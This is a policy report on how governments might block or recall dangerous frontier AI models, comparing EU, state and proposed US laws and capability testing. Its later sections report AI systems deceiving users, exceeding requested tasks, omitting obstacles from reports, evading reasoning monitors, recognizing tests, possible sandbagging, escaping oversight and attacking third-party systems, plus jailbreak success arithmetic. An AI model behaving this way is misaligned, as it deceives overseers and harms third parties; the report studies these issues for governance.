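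Before the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, it must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern", but the Act requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate". A provider could argue in the EU courts that a recall, as the harsher measure, needs at least as much evidence. The provider normally has a right to be heard before the Commission decides. The Commission can also open a "structured dialogue" first and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding, which would resemble the deal South Korea's privacy regulator made with DeepSeek.

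Providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to evaluate models, demand measures and impose fines took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model so far, so nobody knows how much evidence it would require before doing so.

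### Banning a function instead of a model

An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, began to apply on December 2, 2026, the European Commission announced that month. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators added the ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review.

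This ban applies regardless of who developed a model or how large it is. That suits the problem, because an image model trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations can produce fake nudes. A regulator can also try the app and look at the result, rather than having to predict a catastrophe.

A function ban is also less disruptive than the blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, because xAI could keep the chatbot running if it disabled the banned kind of editing. But the ban would be as hard to enforce against people who run image models at home as against other users of downloaded weights, so its main targets will be companies that openly offer apps for this kind of editing.

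The design is harder to apply when the forbidden function looks like a useful one. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to digitally undress a stranger in a photograph, but a request to find flaws in code can come from an attacker or from the programmer who has to fix them. This problem was the core of the dispute over Fable's safeguards. A ban on "helping with cyberattacks" would leave developers and courts to distinguish attack from defense in each case.

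### How California and New York dropped their release bans

California's legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a general ban on dangerous releases, in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as retrained versions of those models if the retraining took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

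Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the weights and make sure it could shut down every copy under its control. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have forbidden release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

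The developer would have applied the standard itself, without an agency approving releases in advance. Outside auditors would have checked its compliance each year, and the state attorney general could have sued. The developer would also have had to consider what others might do with derivative models. This worried companies that publish weights, because they cannot supervise everyone who downloads a model.

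Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection is a fair criticism of any compute threshold, but a weaker reason to have no release standard at all, because a law that misses some dangerous models can still stop others.

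A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the ban. Since January 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above that threshold have had to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

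SB 53 does not let California stop a release, but the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own framework. If that framework commits the developer to withhold any model that fails a certain test, releasing such a model would be a violation. However, the developer writes that commitment and can weaken it later if it publishes its reasons.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As in SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the 2026 amendment replaced most of it with a version of California's law.

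New York's final text has no ban on deployment. Developers must publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator oversees them. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by AEI, a conservative think tank, describes the laws in all three states as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three gives the state a general power to block a dangerous model before release. A state official who receives an alarming incident report can publicize it or pass it to the federal government, but would need another law to take the model off the market.

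### Review before release without a statute

As of early December 2026, the US federal government also had no statute setting a threshold for release. It had only the voluntary review set up by the June 2 executive order, and the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic had given developers good reason to take part.

By December the arrangement had become firmer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed licensing system, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If that is right, American developers already work under something close to licensing, although the June order ruled out any mandatory license.

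Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that in October the White House unveiled the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force later gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Congress has passed no law requiring this, and the consequences of refusing are unclear.

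This system is quick and flexible for the government. An official can ask for a delay the same afternoon a worrying test result arrives. But a developer has no published standard to meet and no decision to appeal, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike. A later administration could also drop the practice without a vote in Congress.

### Four federal proposals

Four proposals would create a legal power to block models. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June that also covered jobs and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. That day, three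 other House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which has since become a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

The fourth proposal comes from a developer, Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft, Politico obtained and published it in October, and Anthropic confirmed it was genuine.

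| Proposal | What triggers a block | Who tests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | An imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed independent organizations | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval before release | Independent organizations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Unacceptable danger, judged alongside federal safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
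| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A court, at the government's request |

The proposals differ most in who has to prove what. Under MONITOR, a developer could not release an advanced model until it had approval, so if the evidence were unclear, the model would stay off the market. The developer could normally ask a federal court to review a refusal, but it would lose sales while it waited. The system also could not start until the regulator was set up and enough qualified testers were found.

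SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the developer releases them or uses them internally. Internal use matters because a company's most capable model is often unreleased. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also let the government's testing center, CAISI, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of the work. They think these powers would be enough to ban fully automated AI research.

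The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under SAFE almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main safety standards would apply from about July 2028. Until then, officials could halt a model but would lack the testing system they are supposed to use to decide when to do so. The sponsors promise developers due process and describe the emergency power as "targeted", for "serious and immediate" dangers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

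Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a court that a model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, before it could block the model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license, and they would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. The developer would get a hearing before a judge ruled and any block took effect, but the delay could be serious if the danger is real and the model is already on sale.

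### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

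The word "imminent" narrows the bill less than its everyday meaning suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk has to exist now or soon, but the disaster itself may be further off. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon next year might already pose an imminent risk under this definition.

The bill is also unclear about whether a risk counts when other AI models already pose it, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June. A risk does not count if the dangerous information is already available from a source other than an AI model. Anthropic's reply that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws would not have met that exception. But help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything a free open-weight model will explain is publicly available.

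The Secretary starts with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. Before deciding, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary may pick the person who runs the hearing.

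The provisional order expires on April 15 at the latest. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings by then. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly by making a new finding on current facts each time. A developer that breaks an order faces penalties of up to $10 million per day, and anyone who willfully breaks one faces up to ten years in prison.

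Courts can review a final order, but they can hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. The Secretary could therefore shut down a model for 45 days before a judge considered whether the evidence justified it. An order as short as the one against Anthropic could, like that one, end without a ruling. Once an order is final, the federal district court in Washington must set a schedule within ten days, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which gives the Secretary considerable room for error.

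In other ways, the bill would correct the faults of the June letter. Each order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for ending the order and, if a repair is possible, the repair needed. The Secretary would have to lift the order once those conditions were met, and answer a developer's application to lift it within 14 days. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. The public would see final orders, with secrets removed, but the Secretary would not have to publish provisional ones, so customers could again spend weeks without knowing why a product had become unavailable.

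The bill would also bar officials, including the President, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not prevent another letter like Lutnick's, which relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future Secretary might argue that this is a separate ground, and a court would have to decide whether it was the real reason for the restriction.

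### Copies, students and small models

An order under the July text would cover models made by retraining, compressing or merging the banned one. It would also cover any model developed after the order that learned in substantial part from the banned model's outputs, including through distillation.

An order can cover a model without binding everyone who has it. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. A stranger who downloaded the weights before the order and has no contact with the developer would probably not be bound, nor would a foreign company that had distilled the model on its own. This hardly matters for a closed model, because only the developer can run it. With an open-weight model, the order could stop the developer, which is easy to find, without stopping others who have the weights.

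The official in charge may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but cannot lower it as training methods improve. If a dangerous model took only 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it, however badly it did in tests, unless it derived from a model already under an order. The EU avoids this problem because it can designate models below its threshold.

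Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed organization to assess how they manage risk. A new, well-funded company with little revenue could train a model above the threshold without such an assessment, and the Secretary would have to learn of any danger some other way.

### Licensing, capture and delay

Supporters of approval before release compare AI with other industries. "No industry gets to police itself", said Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who sponsors SAFE. Rep. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the bill's only Republican sponsor, argued that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Sen. Schiff (2026) argues that Congress failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate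 themselves.

A group of organizations including Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), made a similar argument to Senate leaders in September. They wrote that voluntary openness goes "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked for binding standards that the government sets and independent auditors check. They cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight. Those incidents support the case for outside testing more directly than for licensing, since a developer can lose control of a model it has never tried to release.

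The usual objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that can afford it. OpenAI can hire a hundred people to prepare an application, which may be as many as a startup employs in total. FRONTIER's sponsors tried to avoid this by limiting the bill to a few companies. One of them, Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill applies only to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. High thresholds protect startups for a while, but a company then faces the full cost of the rules just as it starts to compete with the leaders.

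Developers have also complained about cost. The *Washington Examiner*'s "The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill" reports industry criticism of the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties in the June draft. The draft set a penalty of $1 million per violation. For a company that spends billions of dollars on AI, the penalty would matter less than having to show its unreleased models to outsiders.

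A regulator can also end up serving the companies it is supposed to watch, which economists call regulatory capture. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a good grade, but an evaluator who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The July FRONTIER text requires testing organizations to show that they are independent of the industry and has Congress's audit office report on this every year. It also protects them from nearly all lawsuits over disasters caused by models they assessed, which removes one reason to be careful. SAFE avoids private payment by using government staff, but they would work inside the companies and might hope for jobs there.

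Some critics see Anthropic's role in writing the draft as a sign of regulatory capture. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. The argument is plausible, since Commerce needed only a letter in June and would need a judge under the draft. But that letter relied on a disputed reading of export law, and the draft is partly meant to make such orders harder to issue. Anthropic called the draft sensible policy that it had been advocating since June. According to The Next Web, the company later said that the wording on overriding state laws was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

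Slow testing either holds up good models or lets bad ones through. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a plan under which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. The rule's strength would then depend on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI could finish one evaluation a month and developers submitted two, half the models would be released at the deadline without a finished evaluation. If every model instead needed approval and there were no deadline, the queue would grow by one model a month and reach 12 after a year. A deadline therefore gives developers an interest in a slow tester, whereas they have a strong interest in a well-funded one if they need a license.

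The sponsors also disagreed about whether to override state laws. The July FRONTIER text would have overridden state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for AI developers. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected to this and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Many Democrats saw the override as reason enough to reject the bill, while the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that no national compromise was possible without one. Trahan's November revision leaves stronger state laws in place, as do SAFE and MONITOR.

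That change makes it easier for Democrats to support a bill when they take control of Congress in January 2027, but may make it harder to win the Republican votes they still need. It would also let New York restore its ban on deploying dangerous models, while a federal override might have prevented the state from doing so.

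## Testing whether a model is over a capability threshold

The bills in Congress would let officials block a dangerous model, but someone first has to show that the model is dangerous. AI developers have the most practice at showing this, because many test their own models against capability thresholds before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organization that evaluates AI models, lists nine developers with such thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

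The developers wrote these thresholds themselves and can change them. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its safety rules were out of date and said it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### From a feared harm to a decision

A capability threshold starts from a harm that someone wants to prevent, such as an attacker using a model to break into a power company's computers. The developer describes what a model would need to be able to do to make that harm likely, then looks for tasks that would show whether a model can do it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) follows these steps for GPT-6 Astra, which the company was about to release.

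OpenAI calls its threshold for the most dangerous hacking ability "Critical". A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working code that exploits them. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI needed safer tasks than attacking a working power grid. It first used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model had seen test material during training. It then built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody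 had reported.

Experts then led tests against a well-protected browser and operating system. When the browser opened a web page that Astra had prepared, the model's code escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. Astra also found a way to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to judge whether success against these targets would carry over to others, and it concluded that Astra was over the threshold.

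OpenAI had acted before it had all this evidence. On August 7 it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability, expanded its testing, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting on a possibility gave the company a safety margin. A developer can also set a margin numerically. If a score of 60% marks real danger and results vary by ten points between runs, a cautious developer acts at 50%.

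Crossing the threshold did not stop the release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened the safeguards, and decided that they reduced the risk enough to go ahead. It planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced hacking functions at first. That month, by contrast, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had a financial reason to avoid a long delay.

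### Recent decisions on biology and behavior

Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

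OpenAI also has two levels, High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes separate biology tests for each. The company placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the same commentator thinks the model probably didn't deserve a Critical rating in biology, but is "not so confident" of that. The model's scores had fallen slightly on the High-level tests and risen slightly on the Critical-level ones.

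OpenAI's most prominent refusal to release a model was mainly about the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. It did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority and reporting its own actions, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

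A rule based only on hacking ability would probably have treated GPT-6.1 Astra like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had judged safe enough to release. GPT-6.1 Astra differed in its behavior, for which OpenAI had no single cut-off. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. But it left known obstacles out of its reports more often, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve.

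### What moves a score

The same model can get very different scores depending on the software around it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, which organizes the test, verified the higher score. If a law set a threshold of 80% on a test like this, the model's legality would depend on the setup used. For a dangerous skill, the higher score is safer to use, since attackers can also build a setup that suits the model.

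A restrictive setup can hide progress as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had sped up on several measures but not on WeirdML V2, a programming test. This may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not recently trained their models for those conditions.

Developers can lower a model's test score by changing its training data. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. The change made the model less capable, though it still scored far above its predecessor's 33%. But Moonshot later published the weights, so anyone with the missing material and enough computing power could train the model on it. A test of the published version doesn't measure what the model could do after that training.

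Refusals also affect scores. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 biology questions and answers 49 of the other 80 correctly. Its score is 49% if refusals count as wrong answers and about 61% if the tester leaves them out. The 61% score is better for judging what the model knows, and the 49% score is closer to what a user would get from it.

Testers can avoid contamination by using unpublished material, but there is seldom much of it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test for which OpenAI collected 21 private results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Small tests give imprecise scores. A model that solves 16 of 20 problems scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so the test would not settle whether the model is over a threshold of 70%.

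The hardest problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a related result in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), after replaying a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have been safer or may have been better at recognizing the scenario.

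The same doubt applies to one of OpenAI's most encouraging results. After AI agents taking a hacking test broke into a third party's systems, OpenAI built "honeypots", fake targets meant to tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra highly aware of being tested, sometimes without showing it, and also worries about sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. Because a model can hide a skill more easily than it can fake one, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

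### A biology trial with people

Most biology tests measure what a model knows or can plan, but the feared harm depends on what a person can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a more direct test, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

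This is a useful check on alarming benchmark scores. Models can outscore experts on written virology questions, but a beginner also has to handle the equipment and notice when something has gone wrong. However, the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. If AI help had raised the success rate from 10% to 20% in a trial of this size with two equal groups, about eight more people would have succeeded, and a difference that small would usually not be statistically significant.

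The trial also cannot settle a decision about a model released in late 2026, because it tested much older models. Its results appeared in February 2026, months after those models came out. The outside group SecureBio had 18 days between getting GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, which is too short for a laboratory trial. Developers therefore have to rely on quicker tests, and trials like this can show afterwards whether those tests overestimated the danger.

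### With or without safeguards

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of one model with different safeguards. In one test, an AI agent tries to get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8%, while the versions with the full public safeguards refused every request. A law that set its limit at 50% on this test would ban the version without biological safeguards but allow the ones released to the public.

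SecureBio also tested an early version in which OpenAI had turned off the separate biology filters but kept the model's trained refusals. This version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them with the filters off. Testing the finished product would not have revealed this weakness, because the filters blocked everything. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even with the filters off.

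For an open-weight model, the threshold should apply to the model without safeguards, since users can remove them. The choice is harder for a hosted model, because most users will face the full safeguards, but anyone who steals the weights will not, and neither will customers approved for fewer restrictions.

OpenAI first measured Astra's hacking ability with the wider access meant for approved defenders, then separately assessed whether its safeguards were strong enough for a public release. A ban on all models above the Critical threshold would have kept Astra off the market however good its safeguards were.

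The second step needs its own tests. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the filters and account monitoring that support the refusals.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

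Every model is vulnerable to some jailbreaks, so a government needs a way to tell a minor one from an emergency. The June dispute over Fable 5 was largely about this distinction. When the export controls ended, Anthropic proposed four criteria for making it, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Capability gain is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models. Breadth is the number of different attack tasks the technique unlocks. Ease of weaponization is how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, so a technique that works on the first try scores higher than one that needs skilled prompting and many retries. Discoverability is how easily someone else could get hold of the technique.

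Suppose an expert spends two days getting a model to write an exploit for one old printer, and weaker models can write the same exploit. That jailbreak scores low on the first three criteria, and low on the fourth until someone posts it online. A one-sentence jailbreak that is already on a public forum and gets the model to help with every kind of hacking would score high on all four.

The criteria would give officials and developers specific points to disagree about. But capability gain is measured relative to what else is available, so an old jailbreak's score falls whenever another company releases a comparable model, even though the jailbreak is just as harmful. Anthropic's June outline also did not explain how to combine the four scores or what result should lead a government to act. The companies drafting the criteria will have their own products rated by them, which is a good reason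 for someone else to decide what result should lead to government action.

### Computation as a substitute for testing

Counting training operations avoids most of these difficulties. The count doesn't depend on the test setup, and a model cannot lower it by recognizing a test. But better training methods and data keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44. An ability that took 10^26 operations with the 2019 methods and data would take about 2.3 × 10^24 with those of 2025, which is below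 both the American and the European thresholds. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the American threshold, so the exact factor may not hold for frontier models.

For frontier models, the best public evidence comes from pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how far its predictions are from the real text. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

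Extra computation normally reduces loss by less and less, so such a sharp change suggests that OpenAI's methods improved as well. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, together with larger training runs. That is plausible, and it would make the recent pace a poor guide to the future. But a compute threshold would still miss part of the improvement, because a count of operations includes the larger runs but not the accumulated research.

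The data are also limited because they come from one company and the set of code used for the measurement is small. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz (2026), who reports the suggestion in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this is unlikely.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers use loss to set shared limits on their progress. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in data and methods. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of that later training, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.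 A limit on loss would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Loss figures from different companies may not be comparable, because developers divide text into tokens differently and use different data.

A count of all training operations would at least include those spent on reinforcement learning. This count is still useful for deciding which models to test, but it is a poor reason to ban one. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI uses the legal compute thresholds to comply with laws such as the EU's AI Act, but its own release thresholds do not depend on them.

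### How often a test would be wrong

When most models are safe, even a fairly good test can be wrong about many of the models it flags. Suppose developers submit 20 models in a year, and four are over the threshold. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, then on average it catches 3.2 of the four, misses 0.8, and wrongly flags 1.6 of the other 16. A third of the 4.8 models it flags are therefore safe.

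A regulator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A stricter passing score might catch 95% of the dangerous models but wrongly flag 25% of the safe ones. Alternatively, the regulator could hold back a model only if two tests, each as accurate as the original, both flag it. The last row of the table assumes the two tests make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held | Share of holds that are mistaken |
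|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 33% |
| Stricter passing score | 3.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 51% |
| Two tests must agree | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 6% |

Requiring two tests to agree before a model is held back would please developers, but more than a third of the dangerous models would be released. That might be tolerable for hosted models, which a provider can still withdraw, but not for open-weight models. The stricter passing score makes more sense for those, even though about half of the models held back would be held back by mistake.

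The error rates in this example are invented, and the real ones are very hard to measure. A tester would need to know which models were actually dangerous, and the decision not to release a model often removes that evidence. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will find out how it would have behaved with the public.

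## One prohibition drafted both ways

Prohibiting the release of a dangerous model requires a legal text as well as a test, and its drafters can learn a lot from earlier bans. The table compares the main cases by what each measure covered, whether those bound by it complied, what access remained and whether the measure lasted.

| Measure | Coverage | Compliance | Access or substitutes left | Courts and policy |
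|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on two Claude models | Two named models, not rivals with similar skills | Complete; Anthropic cut off Americans too | Other companies' models | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days, before any ruling |
| TikTok law | ByteDance's apps | App stores complied until the Justice Department promised not to penalize them | Installed copies, RedNote | The Supreme Court upheld it; Trump suspended enforcement for a year |
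| Blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok | One service at a time, not published weights | OpenAI complied; DeepSeek did so only partly in Italy | VPNs, other chatbots, downloaded weights | Four of six ended within ten weeks, after the companies made changes |
| Meta's takedowns of LLaMA | Copies on two websites | Both sites complied | Torrents, derivative models | Meta published the next version itself |
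| Federal ban on DeepSeek | DeepSeek's products, not Alibaba's | Too early to tell | All private use | In force in December 2026 |
| US encryption limits | Keys above a fixed length | Large software companies complied | Foreign products, PGP | Commerce relaxed them in 2000 |
| EU rules on systemic-risk models | Models above 10^25 operations and any the Commission designates | No recall so far | Unknown | Untested |
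| OpenAI's own thresholds | Dangerous skills, with behavior judged separately | Voluntary | Rivals' models | OpenAI can rewrite them |

Large companies mostly obeyed. The measures fell short because of what they left out, or because the government stopped applying them.

### Two drafts of the same ban

Suppose a company called Northgate sells hosted access to a model called Kestrel. Officials learn that Kestrel can break into well-protected computer systems without human help. They could ban Kestrel by name or ban every model that can do this. Both drafts assume that an authority has a secret test of 20 realistic systems, and that a model passes if it breaks into fewer than ten.

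| Clause | Named order | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Kestrel, in every version and under any product name | Any model that breaks into at least 10 of the 20 test systems |
| Derivatives | Any model that starts from Kestrel's weights or, after the order, learns mainly from its answers | A derivative of a model over the line counts as over it until a test shows otherwise |
| Forbidden acts | Giving outsiders hosted access or the weights, except approved safety testers | The same acts, until the model has passed |
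| Persons bound | Northgate, its affiliates and successors, and any host that receives the order | Every developer and host that serves users in the country |
| Trigger | Kestrel gives the public a dangerous skill that no other available model gives | Training took more than 10^25 operations, or the authority calls in a smaller model |
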